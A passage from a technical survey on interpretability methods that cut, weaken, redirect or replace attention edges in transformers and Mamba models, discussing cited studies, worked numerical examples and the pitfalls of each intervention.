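Redundancy can make the plot even more misleading. Suppose the last position can get the information in either layer 26 or layer 34, and either is enough. Only a nine-layer window centred on layer 30 covers both, so the plot peaks at layer 30, where nothing relevant happens. A peak in a knockout plot is therefore evidence about the whole window, not the layer at its centre. Repeating the experiment at several widths helps to detect such cases. In this example, the peak would vanish at a width of seven layers and spread out at eleven.

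The window's width also has to suit the model's depth. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used nine-layer windows on language models of several sizes. In the smallest models, the window covered 37.5% of the layers, and the cuts did far more damage than in the larger ones. They think window width could explain this, and recommend narrower windows for small models. Comparing drops across models therefore makes little sense unless the windows cover similar fractions of the layers.

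Cutting the connection in every layer, as Abhinandan and colleagues did, closes the direct route completely but does not show where in the model the reading takes place. It is reasonable to start with all layers to see whether direct reading matters, and to use narrower windows only if it does.

### All heads or a few

Both studies cut the chosen edges in every head of a layer. This requires no knowledge of what the heads do, and it prevents one head from carrying information that another no longer can. But it can't show which heads the task depends on, and it disturbs many unrelated heads.

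Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, cut edges in only two or three heads per model. They wanted to know how models connect a cultural item with the identity it belongs to. Their prompts describe a decision, such as which of two people should present the Indian festival of Holi, and offer three answers: (a) one person, (b) the other, or (c) either. In one version of each prompt, one of the two people has the related identity ("the Indian person"). In the other version, an unrelated identity takes its place. For each version they computed

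$$S = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(a) + P(b)}$$

which is high when the model prefers to treat both people equally. The difference in $S$ between the two versions shows how much the presence of the related identity affects the decision, and they call the size of its average the binding strength. They measured it on 847 pairs of prompts, in four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version.

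They then masked the edges from the related identity's tokens to the item's tokens. The opposite edges don't exist because the item comes earlier in the prompt. Binding strength fell by 12–24% in the instruction-tuned models and by 9–17% in the base models. For the five Holi pairs in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, it fell from 6.00 to 3.95.

As a control, they cut the edges from the *unrelated* identity to the item in the same heads. In the instruction-tuned models, this raised binding strength by 5–6%. In a second control, they drew the same number of other heads at random from the same layers and cut the edges from the related identity in those heads. They repeated this 100 times for each of the four instruction-tuned models. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the selected heads.

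The control with the unrelated identity is the more convincing of the two. It uses the same heads and operation and changes only the query tokens, yet the effect goes in the opposite direction, so a general disturbance of these heads can't explain the drop. The random-head control is easier to pass, even with 400 draws. Many of those heads probably attend only weakly to the item from those tokens, and removing an edge with a tiny weight hardly changes a head's output, whatever the head does. A stricter comparison would use random heads that attend to the item as strongly as the selected ones.

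Most of the binding strength remained after the cut. Floro and Benedetto regard their figures as a lower bound, because later layers may partly compensate for the loss and heads they didn't select may contribute. This is plausible, but the figures would be the same if the heads they cut played only a small part. These heads also affect more than decisions. When the researchers asked directly which identity goes with the item, the same cut weakened the corresponding effect by 5–31% in the instruction-tuned models, and this reduction was smaller than the one for decisions in only one of them.

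### Finding candidate edges

Geva and colleagues chose tokens by their role in the sentence, which works when the sentence has an obvious structure but doesn't help with choosing heads. Floro and Benedetto chose heads using the attention weights. For every head, they measured the attention from each identity to the item, then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the prompt contained the related identity. They used an L1 penalty to discourage reliance on many heads, which removed most heads from the classifier. They repeated this on five splits of the data, with all prompts about the same item on the same side of each split, and kept the heads that the classifier selected at least three times.

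This method is fast because it needs no interventions, but it finds only heads whose attention *pattern* differs between the two kinds of prompt. It would miss a head that attends the same way in both but moves different content. Floro and Benedetto also acknowledge some circularity, because they chose the heads for distinguishing the two kinds of prompt and then tested them on the same distinction. However, the classifier didn't optimise for the contrast between the related and the unrelated identity, and heads chosen in the instruction-tuned models also had an effect in the base models.

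The gradient estimates that Haklay and colleagues use for edges at separate positions avoid the first of these problems, because they include the content a head moves as well as its attention weights. They are still estimates, so they have to be confirmed by actually cutting the edges.

Another option is to change the model so that it has fewer edges to begin with. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continued to train two existing models while penalising them for every edge they used. They gave each edge a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1, and multiplied the attention weight by it after the softmax:

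$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j W_O, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while requiring the model's prediction loss to stay at or below a target close to its original value. The procedure gives more weight to closing gates when the loss is below the target, and more weight to accurate prediction when the loss rises above it.

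The small GPT-2 model ended up using 0.22% of its attention edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. It also scored about as well as before on a range of benchmarks.

On the 64-token sequences that Draye and colleagues used for GPT-2, 0.22% is five to nine open edges per head, depending on whether the percentage includes the pairs that the causal mask forbids. Most queries in a typical head therefore have no open edges. Gates before the softmax could not have produced this result, because masking scores always leaves each query at least one key.

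Models with far fewer edges also have smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues ranked heads and edges by how much the output changed when they replaced each one's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt. They counted how many of the top-ranked heads or edges they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the prompt, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

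However, these circuits come from the retrained models. Draye and colleagues suggest from their results that much of the computation in attention is redundant. The results show that a model can predict almost as well with very few edges after retraining, but they don't show that the original model would still predict well without the other 99.5%, or that it performs a task with the same heads. An edge found in the sparse model is a good candidate for a cut in the original, but it still has to be cut there to test its effect.

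### Models without softmax attention

Knockout needs a separate, removable connection between two tokens, and not every language model has one. Mamba is a family of models that process text with a running state in place of attention. Each layer updates the state at every token and computes its output from it. For one feature of the input $z_i$,

$$H_i = A_i H_{i-1} + B_i z_i, \qquad y_i = C_i H_i$$

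where $H_i$ is the state and $A_i$, $B_i$ and $C_i$ depend on the current token. By the time the model reaches the last token, the state is a blend of everything before it. There is no score for the pair "last token, subject" that a researcher could set to minus infinity.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) judged that cutting single edges would be difficult. One reason is that each layer first passes its input through a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, and then through a nonlinear function. The next token's input to the state therefore contains information about the token under test. Neighbouring tokens can relay this information within a single Mamba layer, whereas a relay in a transformer needs two layers.

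They therefore stopped the chosen token from sending information to *any* later token. In windows of 10 layers, they replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. The closest equivalent in a transformer is value zeroing for all queries, with an average in place of the zeros. On 700 facts, blocking the non-subject tokens in the early-to-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject had the largest effect in the earliest layers and again in layers 43–48. This resembles the findings for GPT-2 and GPT-J, but Sen Sharma and colleagues note that their method also affects all the tokens in between, so it can't show which tokens the last position gets information from directly.

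Endy and colleagues found a way to cut single connections after all. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly turns the output into a weighted sum over earlier inputs, much as in attention:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, z_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i\, A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j$$

Setting $M_{ij}$ to zero removes what token $i$ receives from input $j$ through the state. The convolution remains, so information about $j$ can still leak through its neighbours. This matters less when the source is a whole name, because most of the neighbours belong to the name and the researcher cuts them too.

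They applied this to 672 facts that all of their main models completed correctly. As in GPT-2, cutting the last token off from the subject in the later-middle layers consistently lowered the probability of the right answer. GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens in the early layers, but the Mamba models depended on them only in later ones. Sen Sharma and colleagues reported an early drop, but the two results are compatible if the relation first spreads among the tokens in the middle of the prompt and reaches the last position later. Blocking all outgoing information would interrupt the first step, while cutting only the edges to the last token would interrupt the second.

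In the original version of Mamba, preventing the last token from reading itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. This effect is harder to interpret as a flow of information. Endy and colleagues call it surprising and don't explain it.

Endy and colleagues also found that GPT-2 depended strongly on the first position and the Mamba models did not, which they connect with earlier work on attention sinks. The difference may be partly due to the method. Mamba's entries $M_{ij}$ don't have to sum to one, so setting an entry to zero leaves the others unchanged, like zeroing an attention weight in a transformer. They describe the cut in GPT-2 as zeroing attention weights too, but they adopt the procedure of Geva and colleagues, who masked the scores. If Endy and colleagues also masked the scores, then the cut in GPT-2, unlike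 the cut in Mamba, redistributed the sink's attention to other positions.

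## Weakening an edge instead of removing it

Cutting an edge shows how the model behaves without it, but not how the output changes as the edge gets weaker. To measure that, a researcher can halve an attention weight or lower an attention score by a fixed amount. Researchers call these interventions "soft", but the term covers several properties that don't always occur together.

### What "soft" can mean

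An intervention can be soft in the sense that it removes only part of the edge. For example, halving a weight of 0.30 is softer than setting it to zero.

An intervention can also be soft in that it doesn't change the head's other attention weights. In this sense, setting a weight to zero after the softmax is softer than halving it by changing its score before the softmax, because changing one score changes every weight for that query.

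Another meaning is that the model's activations stay close to values that occur in normal runs. Neither of the other properties guarantees this. If a head always gives a sink at least 90% of its attention, lowering the sink's share to 50% already creates a pattern the head never produces. But if a head gives a certain word almost no attention on half of all prompts, completely removing the edge to that word may create an ordinary pattern.

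Causal inference has its own definition of hard and soft interventions. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) distinguishes them by whether the changed variable still depends on its usual causes. Assigning people an income at random is a hard ("structural") intervention, because income no longer depends on education or family background. Giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year is a soft ("parametric") one, because income still depends on those factors. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives gene knockout as a biological example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one.

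An attention weight depends on the query and the keys. Masking the score before the softmax and zeroing the weight after it both break that dependence, so both are hard interventions in the causal sense. Halving the weight or subtracting 2 from the score is soft, because the weight still depends on the query and the keys. Fixing the weight at 0.15 on every prompt is hard, even though it may remove only half of the edge.

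Eberhardt and Scheines note that a hard intervention has the advantage of breaking any correlation caused by a hidden common cause. This matters less for attention edges, because the researcher runs the same prompt with and without the change, so nothing else differs. It does matter when comparing prompts, because halving an edge removes more attention on prompts where the head attended strongly to the token, and those prompts may differ in other ways too.

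### Partial operators

Let $a$ be the weight of the edge and $f$ a factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the weight by $f$ after the softmax gives

$$a' = f a$$

and leaves the other weights alone, so the row sums to $1-(1-f)a$. Scaling the value vector by $f$ for the same query has the same effect on the head's output, and Zheng and colleagues scaled the BOS token's value in their robot model. Renormalising the row gives

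$$a' = \frac{f a}{1-(1-f)a}$$

and multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-(1-f)a)$.

Adding $\log f$ to the attention score gives the same weights as scaling the attention weight by $f$ and renormalising, as Muhammad and colleagues proved for their gates. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) uses this equivalence to simplify an earlier method, which emphasised part of a prompt by scaling down the attention to everything else.

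Subtracting a penalty $c$ from the score is the same operation with $f = e^{-c}$. Its effect is simplest to state in odds, the ratio of the edge's weight to the weight of everything else:

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = e^{-c}\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

*MORE* (2026) derives a similar rule for strengthening edges. It adds a positive number to attention scores in an image generator so that each image region attends more to the text describing it, but notes that a region can still attend to another subject's text.

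For an edge with a weight of 0.30, the operators give:

| Operation | New weight | Other weights multiplied by | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the weight | 0.150 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Halve the weight and renormalise | 0.176 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Add log 0.5 to the score | 0.176 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 from the score | 0.055 | 1.35 | 1 |

The same penalty removes a smaller fraction of a large weight than of a small one. Subtracting 2 from the score lowers a weight of 0.02 to 0.003, a loss of 86%, but a weight of 0.90 only to 0.55, a loss of 39%. A penalty that nearly removes the edges to ordinary words can therefore leave a sink with most of its attention.

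Renormalising also changes the requested weight. The interpretability tool candle_mi has an option, in its source file *intervention.rs*, that sets a weight to a chosen value and then renormalises the row. If a weight of 0.30 is set to 0.15 this way, it ends up at 0.176.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, encounter the same problem in the other direction. To make a model follow instructions more closely, they raise the attention to the instructions towards a target share by adding the logarithm of the target divided by the current share. They prove that the result lies between $t/(1+t)$ and $t$ for a target of $t$. With a target of 0.10 and a current share of 0.02, it is 0.093. To reach the target exactly, the researcher has to add the logarithm of the ratio of the odds:

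$$\log \frac{t\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-t)}$$

For a change from 0.30 to 0.15, this is −0.89, whereas $\log 0.5$ is −0.69.

### Why neither side of the softmax is always softer

Let $r$ again be what the weakened token would add to the output at full weight, and $s$ the weighted average over the remaining tokens. If the weight falls from $a$ to $a'$, the head's output becomes

$$o' = o - (a-a')\,r \quad \text{without renormalising}$$

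$$o' = o + (a-a')(s-r) \quad \text{with renormalising}$$

These are the formulas for full removal with $a - a'$ in place of $a$. Weakening an edge therefore moves the head's output in the same direction as removing it, but not as far. Changing a score still affects the output differently from changing a weight.

In the worked example with the sink, the name and two unimportant words, the sink had a weight of 0.60 and a value of 0. Halving its weight after the softmax lowers it to 0.30 and leaves the other weights and the head's output of 0.54 unchanged. Adding $\log 0.5$ to its score before the softmax lowers its weight only to 0.43 but raises the output to 0.77, because the name gains attention.

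The opposite happens in the earlier example of a head that splits its attention evenly between two mentions of a name, each with a value of 2. Halving one weight lowers the output from 2 to 1.5. Adding $\log 0.5$ to that mention's score changes both weights but leaves the output at 2. A researcher would therefore edit the score here to preserve the head's output, or edit the weight to leave the other weight unchanged.

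For full removal, Mudarisov and colleagues derived a comparison between $\lVert r-s \rVert$ and $\lVert r \rVert$ that determines which change is smaller. The same comparison gives the same answer when the edge is only weakened, provided both changes leave the same final weight $a'$.

### Multiplying the scores: AtMan

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) weakens edges to find out which parts of an input a model relies on. It multiplies the attention scores of one input token by $1-f$ in all heads and layers, then measures how much worse the model predicts a target word. It sets $f$, the amount of suppression, to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of each score. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries", the prediction error (cross-entropy) is 1.72 without suppression. Suppressing "burgers" gives the highest score of any token, 14.2.

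Multiplying a score by a factor between zero and one moves it towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. AtMan can therefore increase a weight it is meant to reduce, as multiplying by zero can. In the earlier example of a head with four keys, the second key had a weight of 0.30 both before the shift, when its score was 2.71, and after it, when its score was −2.29. Multiplying 2.71 by 0.1 lowers the weight to about 0.04, but multiplying −2.29 by 0.1 raises it to about 0.77.

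The zero point of the scores can also be arbitrary in a trained model. GPT-2 adds a learned bias to every key, which shifts all the scores of a given query by the same amount. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that this shift does not affect attention. Two versions of the model that differ only in their key biases would therefore make identical predictions, but AtMan could suppress a token in one and amplify it in the other.

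Deiseroth and colleagues recognise part of the problem, pointing out that a token with a score of zero still receives some attention. They tested adding $\log f$ to the score instead of multiplying it, where $f$ is now the remaining factor. They found that this worked more naturally in principle with hand-picked factors. It also scored slightly better than multiplication at locating an object in an image when they suppressed one token at a time.

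The logarithm scored slightly worse than multiplication when AtMan also suppressed similar tokens. Images spread the same information over many patches, so AtMan's final version suppresses every token whose embedding is close enough to that of the chosen one, by an amount that depends on the similarity. According to the paper, the logarithm skews these amounts. AtMan had also tuned the similarity threshold and the suppression factor for multiplication, which may have put the logarithm at a disadvantage. It kept multiplication because multiplying and also suppressing similar tokens performed best overall.

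AtMan's benchmarks test whether the tokens it selects match the answer passages or image regions that people marked, so the results don't show that the multiplied edges became weaker. On a question-answering dataset, its average precision was 73.7, against 72.7 for the best competing method. A ranking of tokens can be useful even if some heads respond in the wrong direction, because AtMan measures only the combined effect of all heads.

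Deiseroth and colleagues also report that masking single tokens always did worse than their subtler suppression. This may not be evidence that weakening edges works better than removing them, because a caption describes the masking condition as multiplying by $1-f$. If the caption is right, masking didn't remove any edges, and it differed from their method mainly in not suppressing similar tokens.

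### Moving the weight to another token

Another way to weaken an edge while keeping the sum of the weights at one is to give the lost attention to a single chosen token. If a head gives weight $a_1$ to the tested token and $a_2$ to a donor token, exchanging the two weights changes the output by

$$(a_1 - a_2)(u_2 - u_1)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what the tokens would add at full weight. All other weights stay the same. The tested edge gets weaker only if the donor had less attention, and it disappears only if the donor had none.

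The result depends heavily on the donor. In the worked example, the name has a weight of 0.30 and a value of 2. Swapping its weight with that of the fourth word (weight 0.02, value 1) lowers the output by 0.28. Swapping with the third word (weight 0.08, value −1) lowers it by 0.66. This is a larger drop than either form of full removal causes, even though the name keeps a weight of 0.08.

*Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared this kind of swap with score masking in two object detectors, DETR and DINO. These models make a fixed number of predictions per image, each in its own slot, and the slots attend to one another. For one object in each image, Zhang and Zhang picked the slot with the best prediction (the leader) and the slot with the second best (the competitor). They rated each prediction by multiplying the probability of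 the right class by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

They then masked the attention edge from the competitor to the leader in every head of one layer. As a control, they masked the edge from a different slot to the same leader. They chose this slot, whose box hardly overlapped the object, to resemble the competitor in its attention to the leader and other features. They did this for 710 images per model.

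Compared with the control, masking improved the competitor's own prediction by 0.096 in DETR and 0.037 in DINO. But with each object still matched to the same slot, it lowered the average quality over all objects in the image by 0.006 in DETR and 0.009 in DINO. When slots were rematched to objects after the cut, the loss in DETR was indistinguishable from zero, while DINO still lost 0.007. The measured damage from a cut can therefore depend on whether slots are rematched first.

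For the swap, they exchanged the competitor's weight on the leader with its weight on a slot unrelated to the object. They ran the swap at several nominal strengths and compared each cut with the strength that came closest to it. They measured closeness by how much the weight on the leader changed and by the size (norm) of the immediate change in the message that the competitor received, after taking logarithms and putting both quantities on a common scale. They didn't look at the outcomes when matching.

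Masking still improved the competitor's prediction by 0.081 more than the matched swap in DETR and by 0.035 more in DINO. These differences are nearly as large as the effects of masking itself, so the swap itself seems to have improved the prediction only slightly. Masking also lowered the quality of the full set of predictions more than the swap did, by 0.005 in DETR.

Zhang and Zhang warn that this is not an equal-dose comparison, because even the closest available strength can be far from equal. One adjustable strength also can't generally match two quantities at once, and their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from matching. They list several possible explanations for the difference, including the redistribution of attention, the donor's content, and damage from pushing the model into an abnormal state, but conclude that the data are insufficient to distinguish between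 them.

A second experiment recorded the actual change in each run, on 128 images per model. The differences between the interventions fell within a range declared negligible in advance. However, masking didn't produce the effect required as a check that the experiment could detect anything, so the agreement doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent.

### Plotting effect against dose

A dose-response curve shows the effect at several strengths, from the unmodified model to full removal. The horizontal axis should show how much attention the edge lost, $a - a'$, instead of the factor or penalty the researcher chose. For a sink with a weight of 0.98, adding $\log 0.5$ to the score (a factor of 0.5) lowers the weight only to 0.96. A factor of 0.1 lowers it to 0.83, and a factor of 0.01 lowers it to 0.33. If the effect were plotted against the factor, it would seem to begin suddenly near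 zero, even if it were exactly proportional to the lost attention.

The output of a single edited head changes linearly with $a-a'$, with or without renormalising, so any bend in a plot of the effect against $a-a'$ comes from later computation. When the intervention covers several layers, the first edit changes the inputs to later layers, so the researcher has to record the weight just before and just after each edit in the same run. To compare edits made before the softmax with edits made after it, it helps to plot the effect against the length of the change in the head's output, because equal losses of attention can change that output by very different amounts.

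Plotting the effect of gradually weakening an edge requires a measure that responds to small changes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that accuracy can stay the same while the model loses confidence, as long as the predicted token doesn't change. The log-probability of the right continuation remains informative even when accuracy is near its floor or ceiling. If the plot uses accuracy, a gradual decline can look like a sudden failure. The study also compared the heads it selected with 1,000 random draws of control heads. A curve for one edge needs a similar comparison with other edges that lose the same amount of attention.

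The shape of the curve can help explain why a model withstands an ablation. If a backup component switches on only when the main one fails, its contribution should stay flat while the edge is weakened slightly, then rise as it is weakened further. If the component responds all the time, its contribution should follow a straight line. Full removal gives only one point, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

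Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on neurons that help four language models judge whether a statement is true. They paired true and false statements that were otherwise identical, and moved a neuron's activation in steps, or doses, from its value on one statement to its value on the other. They fitted straight lines to the contributions of later components at three doses. The lines predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose.

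Ahmad and colleagues conclude that most of these components were already working against the neuron before the intervention, and that removing its signal only releases them. They acknowledge that the intermediate doses test only whether the response is smooth, since other smooth curves could also fit. The response levelled off beyond the natural range of the neuron's activations. They also found that setting an activation to zero or to its average gave a different dose on every prompt. Their experiments changed neurons, not attention edges. However, an edge also has a natural range, which is the range of weights the head gives to comparable tokens on other prompts, and doses outside it are harder to interpret.

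In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) weakened a sink in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 by adding $\log \eta$ to its score, with $\eta$ at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. How well the images matched their descriptions hardly changed at any value of $\eta$, but the experiment could have missed a real effect. It used only 32 prompts, and the confidence interval for the change in match score at full removal ran from −0.0034 to +0.0025. That range includes changes larger than 0.002, the level below which Wu and Summa treat a change as negligible. The sweep also appears to have targeted the first position in the sequence, which they found elsewhere in the paper is almost never the real sink in this model.

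Their main experiment used 553 prompts and identified the most attended tokens separately for each head and step. Removing the top token or the top five in one layer again had almost no effect on how well the images matched the text. But the images changed considerably, with a standard measure of visual difference rising from 0.19 to 0.31 as more tokens were removed. The steepness of the curve therefore depends on whether the researcher measures the image's match to the prompt or its difference from the original image.

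## Replacing attention or its content instead of deleting it

Weakening an edge disturbs the model less than removing it, but leaves some of the information in place. To remove all of it, a researcher can instead replace the edge with something ordinary, such as attention to another token or content from another prompt.

The gap matters because later layers adapt during training to what a head usually writes. Suppose a head adds 3 to a neuron's input on every prompt, and the neuron's learned bias of −3 cancels it. This constant carries no information about the prompt. But if a researcher zeroes all of the head's attention weights, the neuron's input falls by 3, and the neuron may fail to activate on prompts where it should. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) warns in a footnote that ablating a head can "break" neurons in this way even if the head had no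 meaningful role.

### Sending the attention to the first token

Since the BOS token often serves as the attention sink, redirecting a head to it imitates the head's idle state. Penzai's *KnockOutAttentionHeads*, a component from a library for inspecting and editing neural networks, does this right after the softmax. It replaces the weights of every query with

$$a'_{ij} = g\,a_{ij} + (1-g)\,b_j$$

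where $b_j$ is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for all others. Setting $g = 1$ leaves the head alone, $g = 0$ redirects it completely, and values in between mix the two. This tests whether the model needs the head to read anything from the rest of the prompt.

Penzai's documentation warns that redirecting attention to BOS may be less effective for heads that never attend to it. Training puts little pressure on such a head to keep its BOS value vector small, so redirecting its attention could write a large, unusual vector into the residual stream.

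A researcher can also redirect a single edge by moving its attention weight to BOS. This changes the head's output by $a_{ij}(u_{\text{BOS}} - u_j)$, where $u_j = v_j W_O$ as before. When the BOS value vector is near zero, this is almost the same as zeroing the weight, except that a bias shared by all value vectors cancels out.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is", which models often complete as if "not" weren't there. In the layers under test, they let the last position attend only to the first token and itself. They acknowledge that this is the same as knocking out attention to all the other tokens, but they prefer to think of it as sending attention to a sink because this should keep the model in a reasonably normal state. In six models of about 7 billion parameters, these two tokens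 already received 64–80% of the last position's attention, averaged over heads, layers and prompts.

We can infer little about individual heads from that average. The method masks scores, so the two remaining attention weights keep their ratio. A head that gave 1% of its attention to BOS and 1% to the current token ends up giving 50% to each, so it writes half of the current token's value vector instead of a hundredth. Penzai's version would put all of that head's attention on BOS.

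Zhou and colleagues first applied the restriction from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Llama-3.1-8B then preferred the right answer to the wrong one on 67.8% of 648 negated prompts, up from 50.5%. All six models improved, by 8 to 21 percentage points. These figures are for the best starting layer, chosen on the same prompts, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. Skipping the later layers altogether, which also removes their feedforward blocks, helped every model less. Late attention therefore seems to promote the wrong answer.

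They then restricted attention in short windows of layers. In Llama, accuracy dropped sharply around layer 14 and rose around layer 17. A second method, which replaced attention outputs with those from an affirmative prompt ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is"), also pointed to the middle layers. They see an advantage in redirection because it brings in nothing from another prompt. If the answer flips after a replacement, the cause may be either the loss of "not" or the content added from the affirmative prompt.

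This is a fair point, but redirection also removes much more information. At layer 14, the last position loses access to "amphibian" and "animal" too, so the drop alone doesn't show that the missing information was about negation. The affirmative prompt differs only in the negation word, so its result is more specific.

### Uniform, average and idealised patterns

Uniform attention gives every permitted token the same weight. The head still receives content from the whole prompt but can no longer weight some tokens more than others, so the experiment tests whether that selection matters.

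The earlier head puts weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 on a sink, a name and two unimportant words, whose values are 0, 2, −1 and 1. Uniform attention sets every weight to 0.25, which gives an output of 0.50, close to the original 0.54. The head no longer favors the name over the unimportant words, but it also no longer puts most of its weight on the sink, and the two changes nearly cancel. In other heads, moving weight off the sink can change the output far more.

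A dataset-mean pattern replaces the weights with their average over many prompts. It preserves the head's consistent behavior, such as attending to BOS or to the previous token, and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. If the example head's average weights were 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, its output would be 0.20. The averaged weights still sum to one, but the head may never produce that pattern on any actual prompt. If a head puts all its attention on the third token in half of the prompts and on the seventh in the other half, the mean pattern puts half on each.

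Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, applied both patterns to the same heads. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings were consistent with two rules. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The second also requires them to be properly nested. Test strings such as "))((" satisfy only the first rule, so a model's answers on them show which rule it learned.

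Many models that followed the nesting rule had heads that tracked violations, meaning positions where the string up to that point has more closing than opening parentheses. Some of these heads always attended to violations. Others attended to violations only if the string's last parenthesis was a violation, and otherwise attended to non-violating positions. Making attention uniform in all heads lowered test accuracy (agreement with the nesting rule) in models with the first kind of head, but raised it in models with the second kind. Both kinds tend to occur in models that follow the rule, but only the first helps to implement it.

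Replacing attention with its mean pattern over the test strings gave the same result, whether Li and colleagues replaced all heads at once or one at a time. On ordinary validation strings, uniform attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. One reason may be that uniform attention is still useful for this task. If a position attends equally to everything so far, the head's output gives the share of opening parentheses, from which the feedforward block can compute whether there are too few. A second layer can then average these results over the string. Li and colleagues cite a proof that uniform attention suffices for checking balanced parentheses, so a model that stays accurate under this ablation may still depend on attention.

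They repeated the comparison on 59 models that turn statements into questions. Each model had at least one head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb, which has to move to the front. Replacing attention with the mean pattern changed accuracy on the revealing sentences by +0.002, and replacing it with uniform attention changed accuracy by −0.007. Both confidence intervals included zero. The two methods agree here as well, but two null results are weak evidence that they are interchangeable.

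Researchers can also test a hypothesis about what a head attends to by replacing its attention pattern with the hypothesized one. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer models, one head attends to the previous token, and a later "induction head" uses its output to continue repeated sequences. For example, after "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once, the induction head predicts "Dursley" at the next "Mrs". Replacing the first head's scores with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating that head. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter that the described pattern doesn't account for.

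### Content from a donor prompt

The other kind of replacement changes the information an edge carries. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, the donor, and records the key and value vectors at one position. In a new run on the original (source) prompt, the chosen query uses the recorded vectors at that position, while all other queries use the normal ones.

Replacing only the value changes the output by $a_{ij}(u'_j - u_j)$, where $u'_j$ comes from the donor. Replacing both the value and the key also changes the query's attention weights, as with Haklay and colleagues' key edges.

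Suppose that the donor contains a competing name, whose value in the example head is −2. Replacing the original value of 2 with −2 lowers the output from 0.54 to −0.66. Deleting the weight lowers it only to −0.06, because deletion removes the evidence for the right answer without adding evidence for another. With a donor, the model may therefore switch to the donor's answer, which deletion can't make it do. If it switches, the edge carries information that determines the answer, and the researcher can tell what that information is about from the difference between the two prompts.

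### An arithmetic model, masked and patched

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used both masking and donor vectors on the same connection. They trained three ten-layer transformers, with different random seeds, to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$ up to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, and the model outputs

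$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

as two decimal characters. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. On combinations of numbers and bases kept out of training, the models were right 99.83% of the time.

The formula suggests that the model computes $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, then the answer. Simple linear readouts ("probes") supported this. In layer 2, a probe at the token that holds $D$ recovered the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This suggests but does not establish that the output positions read the quotient from that token.

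To test this, Darade and Thorat first masked the edges from the two output positions to the $D$ token. They started from the first layer and added later ones, then started from the last layer and added earlier ones.

| Layers with the edges masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.06% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

Reading in the early layers matters most, particularly in layer 1. Layer 0 contributes little, probably because the training prompts gave $N$, $B$ and $D$ in varying order. In layer 0, the output positions can read only a digit, without the label that would identify it as $D$.

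The early and late layers can also partly compensate for each other. Masking layers 0–1 lowers accuracy by 27 points and masking layers 2–9 lowers it by 9, but masking all ten lowers it by 68. The remaining 32% is about what one would expect from guessing $D$ given $N$ and $B$, since most pairs in the dataset allow only three or four positions.

As with other knockouts, these results don't show what the output positions read from the $D$ token, because accuracy would collapse whether they read the quotient or just $D$. Darade and Thorat also note that ablation can put the model in an unnatural state. They therefore replaced the $D$ token's key and value vectors with a donor's, for the output positions only.

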